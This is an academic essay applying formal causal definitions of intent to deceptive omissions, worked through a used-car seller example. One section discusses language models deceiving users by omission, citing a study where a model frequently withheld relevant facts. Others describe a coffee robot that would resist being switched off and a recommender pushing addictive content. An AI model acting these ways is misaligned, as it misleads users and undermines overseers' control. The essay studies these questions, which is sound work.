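# Does a silent agent intend the false belief it profits from? Formal definitions of intent applied to deceptive omissions

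## Staying silent about a mistake: the case and the concepts

A deceptive omission is a deception in which someone, by not saying or not doing something, causes another person to form or keep a false belief. Most philosophical writing on deception concerns lies, where there is a false sentence to examine. An omission has no such sentence, so whether the silent party deceived anyone depends heavily on what that party intended. Philosophers have long found intention hard to define, and computer scientists have recently tried to define it mathematically.

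Suppose a buyer assumes that a used car is sound. The seller knows that the gearbox is failing and did nothing to create the buyer's assumption, but could correct it. If the buyer remains mistaken, the buyer pays the asking price and the sale is worth 10 to the seller. If the buyer learns the truth, the buyer still takes the car but pays less, and the sale is worth 7 to the seller. The seller stays silent. Does the seller intend the buyer's mistake, or merely allow it?

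There is a case for either answer. The extra 3 comes entirely from the buyer's error, so the error looks like the seller's method. Yet the seller did nothing to cause it and may not want the buyer to be wrong about anything, since a buyer who knew about the gearbox and still paid the asking price would have suited the seller just as well. The sale is an invented example, so every calculation on it applies a published definition to a case that the original paper does not discuss.

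### Lying, deceiving and saying nothing

On the usual definition, the seller has not lied. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional account of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. So-called lies of omission involve no statement, so they are not lies on this account. Silence can count as a lie only when it serves as a statement, for instance as a signal that the parties agreed on beforehand. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions; the court took this for a negative answer, and the juror was guilty of perjury. Fallis's *Lying and omissions* allows that not speaking may be lying wherever the context lets one construe it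 as a communication. The car seller's silence is neither an answer to a question nor an agreed signal.

Deceiving is a broader notion than lying and doesn't require a statement. On the traditional definition in Mahon's entry, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so a seller has not deceived a buyer who sees through the trick. The definition fits the car sale badly because the buyer had the false belief before the seller was involved. Many philosophers therefore add that one can also deceive by causing a person to *continue* in a false belief they would otherwise have lost.

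Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive", which Mahon summarises, draws finer distinctions. It separates deception by commission, in which the deceiver causes or prevents a change, from deception by omission, in which the deceiver lets things take their course. It also separates positive deception, which leaves the victim with a false belief, from negative deception, which leaves the victim without a true one. Positive and negative deception can each have two effects, and each effect can come about by commission or omission, which makes eight kinds. The table illustrates them with variants of the car sale.

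| What happens to the buyer | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief (positive) | The seller claims that the gearbox is new | The seller watches the buyer misread the service log and says nothing |
| Continues in a false belief (positive) | The seller hides a mechanic's report that the buyer was about to read | The seller does not correct the buyer's assumption |
| Loses a true belief (negative) | The seller distracts a forgetful buyer until a friend's warning slips away | The seller lets the buyer forget the warning |
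| Does not gain a true belief (negative) | The seller removes a recall notice from the glovebox | The seller does not mention the recall to a buyer who has no view on it |

The running example is positive deception by omission, the right-hand entry in the second row, in which the buyer continues to hold a false belief. Mahon illustrates this kind with an adult who does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. He doubts that the negative kinds are deception, because a person kept ignorant of something does not necessarily hold a false belief about it. For example, someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from someone who thinks it is Riga.

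Accounts differ on whether the silence in the second row counts as deception. Mahon's definition in *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007) allows for a false belief that merely continues, but according to his encyclopedia entry, it also requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on which the victim bases the belief. A seller who only keeps quiet seems to provide no such evidence, unless the buyer reasons that an honest seller would have spoken up. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, adopts the same evidence condition and discusses a similar case, in which an estate agent does not tell a customer that the last tenant moved out because of noisy neighbours. Heidenreich classifies this as withholding information, which means failing to offer information that would correct a false belief or help someone form a true one, where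 the result of that failure is intentional. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise distinguishes between lying, deception and withholding information.

The disagreement over the label matters less than it might seem, because nearly every definition requires intent. The seller who "withholds information" must aim at a certain result, just as the seller who "deceives" must. Chisholm and Feehan, the exception, held that people can deceive unintentionally, so on their view the seller deceives the buyer even if the seller forgot about the gearbox. Those who reject that view need to explain what separates the forgetful seller from the calculating one, and the definitions above use the word "intentionally" without explaining that difference.

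### Intending the silence and intending the mistake

The seller in the example kept quiet deliberately, but that does not establish that the seller intended the buyer to hold a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the further intention *with which* one does it. A seller can keep quiet intentionally out of shyness or on a lawyer's advice, without aiming to affect the buyer's beliefs. The remaining question is the further intention with which the seller keeps quiet.

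Bringing about a result intentionally also does not always mean intending it. The same entry discusses a worker who is employed to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. On the entry's reading, the worker poisons the inhabitants intentionally but neither intends nor desires the harm. If the definition of deceiving uses "intentionally" in this broad sense, a seller who merely foresees that the buyer will stay mistaken satisfies that part of it. On a stricter reading, the seller must intend the buyer to stay mistaken.

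The law distinguishes direct from oblique intent. *Direct intent* is bringing about an outcome as an end or as a means to one. *Oblique intent*, also called indirect intent, is acting while almost certain of a side effect that one does not seek. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if the insurance money were coming anyway, but he would want it just as much if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore directly intends the payout, and at most obliquely intends the loss of the car.

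An agent directly intends the means to its goal, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and run the espresso machine, because each is a step towards the coffee. But an agent doesn't necessarily intend a likely outcome. They also describe a robotic surgeon whose patient will probably die during an operation but will certainly die without one. The surgeon expects the death but does not intend it.

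The buyer's mistake could fall on either side of this line. In the original sale it looks like a means, since the asking price depends on it. But a second seller might have already signed a contract at a fixed price that no disclosure can alter, and say nothing about the gearbox because a long conversation would mean missing a train. This seller also knows about the defect and foresees that the buyer will drive away mistaken. An onlooker would see the same silence and the same false belief in both sales. The sellers differ in their purpose for staying silent, so a definition of intent has to distinguish them by that purpose.

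### The sale as a causal model

To state that difference exactly, one needs a way of writing down how the seller's choice leads to the seller's payoff. A *structural causal model* does this with variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of its causes. The car sale needs four variables:

- the decision *D*, which is either *silent* or *tell*;
- the buyer's belief *B*, which is *mistaken* if *D* = *silent* and *corrected* if *D* = *tell*;
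- the purchase *P*, which is *at the asking price* if *B* = *mistaken* and *at the lower price* if *B* = *corrected*;
- the payoff *U*, which is 10 if the purchase is at the asking price and 7 if it is at the lower one.

A graph of the sale, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, is a single chain: *D* → *B* → *P* → *U*. Such graphs contain no loops, so no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly.

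The equations assume that the gearbox is failing, that the buyer arrived believing otherwise, and that the buyer trusts what the seller reports. These are background factors, which the model does not explain. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to these factors. A richer model could let them vary, so that some cars are sound and some buyers bring a mechanic, and assign a probability to each setting.

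The decision has no equation because the seller chooses it. Instead, the agent follows a *policy*, a rule that fixes what it does given what it observes, such as "mention cheap faults and keep quiet about expensive ones". The policy and the setting together determine the value of every other variable. Ward and colleagues use models of this type, which they call structural causal influence models. In these models, one agent has a decision variable and one or more utility variables.

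Unlike a flow chart, such a model allows an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. To intervene, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The results for the car sale are easy to compute.

| Intervention | Payoff if silent | Payoff if telling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
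| Belief set to *mistaken* | 10 | 10 |
| Belief set to *corrected* | 7 | 7 |
| Purchase set to *at the asking price* | 10 | 10 |

When an intervention sets the buyer's belief to *mistaken*, the buyer goes on thinking that the car is sound even if the seller describes the failing gearbox. That scene is strange, but the computation is straightforward. An observer who learned of the buyer's mistake could infer that the seller had kept quiet, but a mistake set by intervention supports no inference about the seller, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the seller's decision to the buyer's belief.

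Under that intervention, the seller no longer has a reason to prefer silence, because both options pay 10. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 formal test of intent relies on this kind of comparison. Setting the purchase price has the same effect on the payoffs, which is a first sign that a simple chain may not show whether the seller wanted the mistake itself or only the money that followed from it.

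The results also depend on how one draws the graph. Suppose the seller dislikes admitting faults, and doing so lowers the seller's utility by 1. The graph then needs a second arrow, directly from *D* to *U*. With the buyer's belief fixed at *mistaken*, silence yields 10 and telling yields 9, so the seller still has a reason to stay silent that does not depend on the buyer's belief.

Ward and colleagues note that a causal influence model can represent either the agent's beliefs or the actual environment, and that the first reading is standard for intent. If the seller wrongly thinks that the buyer has read the inspection report, then in the seller's model silence leaves the buyer fully informed, and the buyer's continuing mistake is not part of the seller's plan. Neither version of the graph shows by itself whether an arrow from *silent* to *mistaken* is legitimate when the belief was there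 first. That question belongs to the theory of causation by omission.

### Why artificial agents need a formal definition

A human seller can try to explain why he never mentioned the gearbox. The explanation may be self-serving, but the seller has some access to his motive, and listeners know such motives from their own experience. Neither is true of a trained AI system. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a survey of deceptive model outputs, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's explanations of its answers may not reflect the processing that produced them. Ward and colleagues add that it is difficult to examine the causal model of the world, if any, on which such a system acts.

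Researchers have often responded by leaving intent out. Ward and colleagues cite work that defines lying for language models without it, on the grounds that nobody has clearly defined intention for them, and work on manipulation that describes a system only as acting "as if" it pursued an incentive. Shi and colleagues count as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. This makes deception easier to measure, but it classifies a sales chatbot's silence about the gearbox the same way whether the chatbot is protecting the price or its training favoured short answers. To account for this difference, they distinguish behavioural from strategic deception. Strategic deception requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected the output on that basis. The last requirement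 is close to direct intent and most needs to be stated exactly.

The lack of a definition causes the most trouble for omissions. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, all of which test whether models fabricate. Only 18% test whether they omit, partly because a test of omission has to specify what the model should have said. Yet omission may well be more common than fabrication. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A second AI model rated the replies for deception on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 49.7 for omission on the scenarios that invited omission, compared with 6.2 for fabrication on those that invited fabrication.

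The omission score is probably somewhat too high, because the rater sometimes marked a reply down for leaving out details the user did not need. The results also come from one older model and may not carry over to others. Even a perfect rater would have recorded only that a relevant fact was missing. To tell whether the model left it out *in order to* keep the user mistaken, we would need to know what the model would have done if the user had been certain to stay mistaken anyway. Ward and colleagues propose to define intent by the answer to this kind of question, which an experimenter can investigate without relying on the system's account of itself.

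## Intent as a counterfactual: the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done instead, they assume that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option with the highest average payoff, weighted by probability. They then show that this simple idea fails in some cases and replace it with a longer definition.

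### The simple test and the bomb with two victims

Under the simple test, only the first of the two sellers from the previous section intends the buyer's mistake. The first seller wants to protect the price, and would have no reason to keep quiet if the buyer were going to stay mistaken anyway. The second has a train to catch. Suppose the sale is worth 10 to this seller whatever the buyer believes, and missing the train by speaking up subtracts 2. Silence is then worth 10 and telling the buyer is worth 8. Holding the buyer's belief fixed changes neither figure, so the second seller would have kept quiet anyway.

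Legal theory has similar tests. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a 1990 definition by Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The same paper quotes a test of failure, on which people intend the effects without which they would regard their action as having failed. In this test we imagine that the outcome does not happen, whereas in the simple test we can imagine that it happens regardless. Both tests give the same results for the two sellers. If the buyer notices the gearbox unaided, the first seller's silence has achieved nothing, while the second seller still catches the train.

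The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. At first, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. Under the test, he therefore intends only Rufus's death, which is the correct result.

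Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If either Rufus or Sibella were about to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. By the simple test he intends neither death, although he wants both.

Silence can have the same structure. Suppose a dealer is selling two cars with the same gearbox fault to two buyers standing side by side, so that warning one would correct both. Each buyer's mistake is worth 3 to the dealer, silence is worth 20 in total, and telling is worth 14. If the first buyer were certain to stay mistaken, telling would be worth 17, so the dealer would still keep quiet. The same holds for the second buyer. The dealer would therefore count as intending neither mistake, and the result would be the same for each mistake if there were a hundred such buyers.

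### The definition in full

The full definition looks at the choice from the agent's own point of view, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call an *epistemic state*. It has three parts:

- the possibilities that the agent considers, each of which is a causal model together with a setting of its background factors (the agent may be unsure about the equations as well as the facts);
- a probability for each possibility;
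- a utility for each *world*, meaning each complete assignment of values to the variables that the model explains.

The definition also needs a *reference set*, REF(*a*), of alternatives to compare with the chosen action *a*. It never contains *a* itself. If the agent has only two options, the set contains the other one. With more options, the modeller has to choose which alternatives to include, and the choice can change the verdict.

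Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of *a*. Write EU(*a′*, *S* held) for the expected utility of doing *a′* instead, while an intervention gives every variable in the set *S* the value it would have had under *a*. One works out that payoff in each possibility separately and then takes the weighted average. The agent *intends to affect* the variables in a set *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O′*, containing at least everything in *O*, that meets two conditions:

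- (a) EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, *O′* held) for at least one *a′* in REF(*a*);
- (b) for every strict subset *S* of *O′*, EU(*a*) > EU(*a′*, *S* held) for every *a′* in REF(*a*).

Condition (a) means that once the variables in *O′* are sure to turn out as they would under *a*, some alternative is at least as good as *a*. Condition (b), minimality, requires that no smaller set has this effect. The definition uses the larger set *O′* to handle cases like Louis's, in which one outcome is only part of the reason for acting. Planting the bomb gives Louis a payoff of 100 in both versions of the story, leaving aside the risk of jail. The table gives his payoff if he does not plant it.

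| Deaths held fixed | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When Louis wants both dead, only the last row reaches 100, so the smallest set that passes contains both deaths, and he intends to affect each. When he wants only Rufus dead, Rufus's death passes on its own. The pair also passes but isn't minimal, so Sibella's death is a side effect. The dealer with two buyers is like Louis when he wants both dead. Telling pays 17 with one mistake held fixed and 20 with both, so the dealer intends to affect both beliefs.

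*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates condition (b) so that it checks only the smaller sets that still contain *O*. This change would make Sibella's death count as intended even when Louis wants only Rufus dead. Her death fails the test alone but passes it together with Rufus's, and the restated condition never checks Rufus's death by itself. The original condition excludes Sibella's death because it checks every smaller set, including the one that contains only Rufus's.

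One of those smaller sets is the empty set, so condition (b) also requires the chosen action to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set when nothing is held fixed. On this definition, someone who is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet does not intend anything by keeping quiet.

### From affecting a variable to intending a value

So far the definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient survives, but not the values the agent intends them to take. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes that only removing part of a lung can save a cancer patient. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor operated to affect whether the patient lived, and so intended to affect that variable, but did not intend the death.

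They therefore add a second definition. By doing *a*, an agent *intends to bring about* the value *o* of *O* if:

- the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*;
- the agent thinks it possible that *a* results in *o*;
- of all the values of *O* that the agent thinks possible under *a*, none has a higher expected utility than *o*.

The doctor thinks the operation may cure or kill the patient and prefers the cure, so the doctor intends the cure regardless of the actual result. Ashton points out that an agent can therefore intend an outcome that never occurs, which suits a legal system that punishes failed attempts.

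The third condition is demanding. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that it sounds strange to say someone who buys a lottery ticket *intends* to win the $5,000,000 jackpot. They suggest saying "hopes" instead, and add that one might then count every reasonably good outcome rather than only the best.

Ward and colleagues find a more serious problem. The definition can imply that an agent intends a lucky outcome it cannot influence, and does not intend the outcome it acted to bring about. Their example is a recommender algorithm that shows addictive content to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the algorithm but has nothing to do with what it showed. By the third condition, the algorithm intends only the watch time while the user is asleep.

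The same problem can arise in the car sale. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the buyer takes the car for a rare edition and pays a price worth 15 to the seller, whatever the seller says about the gearbox. If a single variable covers everything the buyer believes about the car, silence may leave the buyer thinking that it is rare or only that it is sound. The seller gains more from the first belief, so under the definition the seller intends that belief and not the second, even though silence protected only the second. Using separate variables for the two beliefs removes the problem here, but the modeller has to know to separate them.

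### The silent seller, step by step

This section applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions to a new case, since they do not discuss silence or deception. They distinguish intending an action from intending its outcome. An agent intends an action if the agent performs it, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. The seller's silence easily meets this definition. Determining whether the seller also intends the buyer's mistake takes four steps, with *silent* as the chosen action and *tell* as the only member of the reference set.

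1. Silence pays 10 and telling pays 7. Silence is strictly better, so the empty set fails condition (a).
2. Hold the buyer's belief at *mistaken*, its value under silence, and let the seller tell. The buyer still pays the asking price, and the seller gets 10. This equals the payoff from silence, so the belief alone passes condition (a).
3. The only smaller set is the empty one, which failed. The belief alone is therefore minimal, and the seller intends to affect it.
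4. In this model, silence can only leave the buyer mistaken, so no other possible value is better for the seller. The seller intends to bring about the mistake.

The same reasoning applies to the purchase at the asking price, so the seller intends that too. This is the right result for direct intent, which covers means as well as ends. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) classes the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition as one of direct intent.

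The seller can intend the buyer's false belief even when silence is not certain to produce it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer hears the gearbox grinding on the test drive. Silence is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 to the seller on average. Telling the buyer would also be worth 9.4 if the buyer's belief in each case were held fixed at what it would be under silence. Of the two beliefs that silence might leave, the mistaken one is better for the seller. The seller therefore intends the mistaken belief even if the buyer ends up hearing the noise and paying less. In that case, the seller has not deceived anyone on the traditional definition, but has still intended to.

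The definition gives a different result for a forgetful seller, who believes that the gearbox is sound and so sees no mistake to correct and nothing to gain from silence. The empty set passes the test, so this seller intends nothing about the buyer's belief. The definition thus explains the difference between the forgetful and the calculating seller, which the word "intentionally" left unexplained.

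The result for the calculating seller depends on the tie in step 2. If condition (a) required the alternative to be strictly better, this seller would not intend the mistake. An earlier version of the theory, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. It uses influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, states of the world and utilities. It defines an intention as a smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the agent's best policy. It also subtracts a small amount of utility when the agent departs from what it would do by default.

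If silence is the seller's default, removing the buyer's belief from the diagram still leaves silence better by that small cost. The best policy does not change, so the seller does not intend the mistake. If disclosure is the default, perhaps because the law requires it, removing the belief makes disclosure the better policy, so the seller does intend the mistake. The 2018 definition avoids this dependence on the default if the modeller gives the small cost its own variable. The belief and the cost then pass the test together, as the deaths of Rufus and Sibella do.

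Ashton objects to the kind of comparison made in step 2 because it requires a utility for combinations of events that could not occur, such as an insurance payout for an explosion that never happened. Ashton wonders whether a utility function that covers such cases already contains causal information. This matters little for the car sale, since the asking price is worth the same to the seller however it came about. It matters more when someone protects a friendship by saying nothing good or bad about a friend's bad poem. The comparison then requires a utility for the friendship in a world where the friend has heard the criticism and still believes there was none, and it is hard to say what that utility would be.

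### A rule for payoffs that add up

The calculation for the seller extends to a large class of cases. Suppose that silence and telling differ in several consequences, and that the agent's payoff is a sum with one term for each. Let the *contribution* of consequence *i*, written *cᵢ*, be the expected value of its term under silence minus its expected value under telling. The advantage of silence is then the sum of the contributions:

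EU(silent) − EU(tell) = *c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*

Now hold some set *S* of consequences as they would be under silence, and let the agent tell. The terms for those consequences no longer differ between the two options, so their contributions disappear from the sum:

EU(silent) − EU(tell, *S* held) = the sum of *cᵢ* over the consequences outside *S*

Condition (a) requires this difference to be zero or less, so a set of consequences passes exactly when the contributions of the consequences outside it add up to zero or less. For the dealer with two buyers, each belief contributes 3. A set containing only one of the beliefs fails because it leaves out a contribution of 3, while the set containing both passes because it leaves out nothing.

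The rule settles the case in which silence benefits the agent only because the listener stays mistaken. Silence has an overall advantage, so the contributions add up to more than zero, but without the belief's contribution they add up to zero or less. Holding the belief fixed therefore removes the advantage, while holding nothing fixed leaves it in place. The belief passes the test and the empty set fails, so the belief alone is minimal and the agent intends to affect it. If the mistaken belief is also the best for the agent of all the beliefs that silence might leave, the agent intends the mistake.

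This result is a consequence of the definition rather than a theorem in the 2018 paper, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The reference set contains only telling.
- The payoff is a sum, so the value of one consequence does not depend on another.
- The list of consequences covers every way in which the choice affects the payoff, including any effort or embarrassment in speaking.
- The listed consequences do not cause one another.

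The fourth assumption allows the belief to have effects of its own. In the car sale, the belief determines the price, so holding the belief fixed also fixes the price, and the price counts as part of the belief's contribution. The assumption rules out listing two consequences separately when one leads to the other.

If the second assumption fails, the definition still works but the rule does not. Suppose a couple are buying the car and will haggle if either of them learns about the gearbox. The seller's extra 3 depends on both of them staying mistaken, so it can't be divided between the two beliefs. Telling them would earn the seller 7 if only one of them remained mistaken and 10 if both did, so under the definition the seller intends both mistakes.

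A consequence that contributes nothing, or counts against silence, never belongs to a minimal set. If a set containing it passes, the set without it passes too, because taking it out adds nothing positive to what is left over. This is how the definition excludes side effects. For the seller with a train to catch, the train contributes 2 and the buyer's false belief contributes 0, so the belief is a side effect no matter how sure the seller is that the buyer will form it.

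The certainty of a side effect matters in law, though. Ashton applies the definition to a plane owner who plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will almost certainly die if it explodes. The owner directly intends the payout but not the deaths, yet English courts can treat such a killing as murder because of oblique intent. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, under which an agent who directly intends one outcome obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability is above some threshold, given either the action alone or both the action and the intended outcome. The latter condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, since the deaths are still almost certain if it does.

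Ashton's test for side effects does not use the agent's utilities. The seller with the train to catch is certain that silence will leave the buyer mistaken, and so obliquely intends the mistake at any threshold below 1. The same goes for almost anyone who knowingly leaves a mistake uncorrected for some other purpose.

### When one valued outcome causes another

The assumption that consequences do not cause one another is easy to violate. Sander Beckers suggested an example to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that shows what happens when it fails. A student can study for an exam, but studying lowers her utility by 1. If she studies, she gets good grades, and the grades get her a job. She values the grades at 10 and the job at 10, so her total utility is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

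Suppose she does not study but an intervention gives her good grades. The job follows from the grades, and she gets 20, so the grades pass alone. If an intervention gives her only the job, she gets 10, which is less than the 19 she gets by studying, so the job fails. Grades and job pass together, but that set isn't minimal because the grades are enough. So she does not intend to get the job, even though the job alone would have been worth studying for.

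A silent seller can escape in the same way. Suppose the buyer trusts only mechanics. If the seller mentions the gearbox, the buyer orders an inspection, the mechanic finds the fault and the price drops. If the seller says nothing, there is no inspection. As before, the sale is worth 10 to the seller if the buyer stays mistaken and 7 if the buyer learns of the fault, but an inspection would also take an afternoon of the seller's time, worth 2. The seller therefore gets 10 by staying silent and 5 by telling the buyer.

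| Held fixed while the seller tells | Payoff | Result against 10 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Fails |
| The buyer stays mistaken | 8 | Fails |
| No inspection takes place | 10 | Passes |
| Both | 10 | Passes, but is not minimal |

On this model the seller intends to avoid the inspection but does not intend the buyer's mistake, which counts as a side effect even though it is worth 3 to the seller and the afternoon only 2. If the afternoon were worth nothing to the seller, holding the mistake fixed would raise the payoff from telling to 10, and the seller would intend the mistake.

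Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the student example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, so that she values the accomplishment rather than the grades themselves. Neither the accomplishment nor the job passes the test alone, but the two pass together, so she now intends to get the job. The same repair works for the seller if the lost afternoon gets its own variable, separate from the inspection that causes it. If only the afternoon is held fixed as free, the inspection still reveals the fault and telling is worth 7. If only the buyer's mistake is held fixed, telling is worth 8. If both are held fixed, telling is worth 10, so the two form a minimal set and the seller intends the mistake.

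The seller has the same beliefs, options and payoffs in both models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, as in their version of the trolley problem, and that people may disagree about which model is right. In cases like these, it is sensible to give each thing the agent values its own variable, with no other valued thing downstream of it. If a modeller instead merges the inspection and the lost afternoon into one variable, the definition implies that the seller did not intend to leave the buyer mistaken.

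## Intent as an instrumental goal: causal influence models and games

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only as a means to something else, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intent that covers both instrumental and final goals. They keep the central idea of the 2018 definition but compare whole policies instead of single actions, and consider outcomes one setting at a time. This lets them drop the requirement that an intended value be the best possible, which caused the problem with lucky outcomes.

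### Means and ends

One of Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent is *means-end consistency*, under which an agent that directly intends a final result must also intend the intermediate results it has to bring about first. Ward and colleagues check this with their coffee robot, which has to acquire beans, run the espresso machine, and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee arrives. The robot attaches no value to staying on, but it intends to resist the switch-off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

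The counterfactual test gives this result step by step. If someone guaranteed the beans, a plan that skipped them would serve the robot just as well, so the robot intends to acquire them. The same goes for the other steps. The result also holds if the only alternative is to do nothing and the robot's decision controls each step separately. Guaranteeing the beans alone would then not be enough, because nobody would run the machine. An idle robot would get the coffee if all three steps were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. The three steps therefore form a minimal set, and the robot intends each of them.

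The car sale is a shorter plan of the same kind, with the buyer's mistake as the intermediate step.

### Policies and settings

A means can work in some circumstances and fail in others. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the minefield is to the east, and west when it is to the west. Sometimes the signal never arrives and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it heads for the mines, the spy gets the desired outcome but does not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone the same way whatever the spy had signalled.

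To separate such cases, the definition uses a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable only in a given set of settings *w*. In each setting in *w*, the intervention gives the buyer's belief *B* the value it would have had if the seller had stayed silent. In every other setting, *B* follows its usual equation.

Now suppose that an agent follows a policy π, and let REF(π) be a reference set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcome of the variables in *O* in setting *e* if there is a set *Y*, containing at least everything in *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y*, such that:

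1. the settings for each variable in *O* include *e*;
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, *Y* held in those settings) for at least one π′ in REF(π);
3. no smaller selection of variables or settings meets condition 2.

As before, "held" means that a variable takes the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy. Condition 3 applies minimality twice, removing both variables and settings that the agent's reasons do not require.

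In the basic car sale, which has only one setting, the new definition reduces to the 2018 definition of intending to affect a variable. By the same calculation as before, the seller intentionally causes both the buyer's mistake and the purchase at the asking price.

The belief and the purchase together do not form a minimal set, because holding either one is enough. Strictly speaking, the seller therefore intends each individually, but not the pair. This is odd but harmless if one asks about each outcome separately. The more serious problem of the merged inspection and lost afternoon also carries over from 2018.

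### Buyers who would not listen

Suppose that one buyer in five ignores anything a seller says about a car, and that the seller cannot identify these buyers. With a buyer who listens, the seller earns 10 by staying silent and 7 by telling, as before. A buyer who doesn't listen stays mistaken and pays the asking price either way, so the seller earns 10 with both options. On average, the seller earns 10 by staying silent and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6 by telling.

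| Settings in which the belief is held at *mistaken* | Average payoff from telling | Result against 10 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | Fails |
| The buyer would not listen | 7.6 | Fails |
| The buyer would listen | 10 | Passes |
| Both | 10 | Passes, but is not minimal |

Under the 2024 definition, the seller intentionally causes the mistake only if the buyer would have listened to a warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition instead holds the belief fixed in every setting at once, as in the last row, and requires the set of variables to be minimal but not the set of settings. The belief meets this requirement, and *mistaken* is the only value it can have under silence, so the seller intends to bring about the mistake. None of the 2018 conditions depends on which setting is the actual one, so the result is the same when the actual buyer would have ignored a warning.

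The two definitions give different results only when the seller is unsure whether the buyer will listen. A seller who knows the buyer will not listen gets 10 from either option, and under both definitions intends nothing by keeping quiet.

The 2018 result has some merit. A seller facing an unreachable buyer has the same plan and beliefs as one facing a buyer who would listen, so someone judging the seller's character might treat them alike. The 2018 definition better identifies what the seller was aiming at, but the 2024 definition better identifies which mistakes the seller brought about on purpose, which is what matters if deceiving means intentionally *causing* a false belief. Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, meaning that the decision made a difference to the outcome.

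The two definitions differ in a similar way when silence fails because the buyer hears the gearbox grinding on the test drive. On the 2018 definition, the seller still intends the mistake. On the 2024 definition, the seller intentionally causes the mistake only in the settings where the buyer hears nothing, since in the others the buyer makes no mistake. Ashton also requires that intent not depend on success, and Ward and colleagues argue that their account meets this requirement because intent depends on the agent's model, not on what really happens. They are right in that the unlucky seller's model still contains the settings in which silence would have worked. To convict someone of an attempt, a court would have to consider those settings as well as the actual one.

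The published version of the unreachable-buyer objection is the sleeping viewer, introduced in the previous section. A user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and a recommender algorithm knows which. The algorithm can show comedy, drama or addictive content that any user will watch, and it receives a utility of 1 if the user watches. If it shows addictive content, it intentionally causes the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user were guaranteed to watch. In another setting, the user falls asleep and "watches" whatever the algorithm shows. This setting belongs to no minimal set, so the algorithm does not intentionally cause the outcome there. The 2018 definition gives the opposite results.

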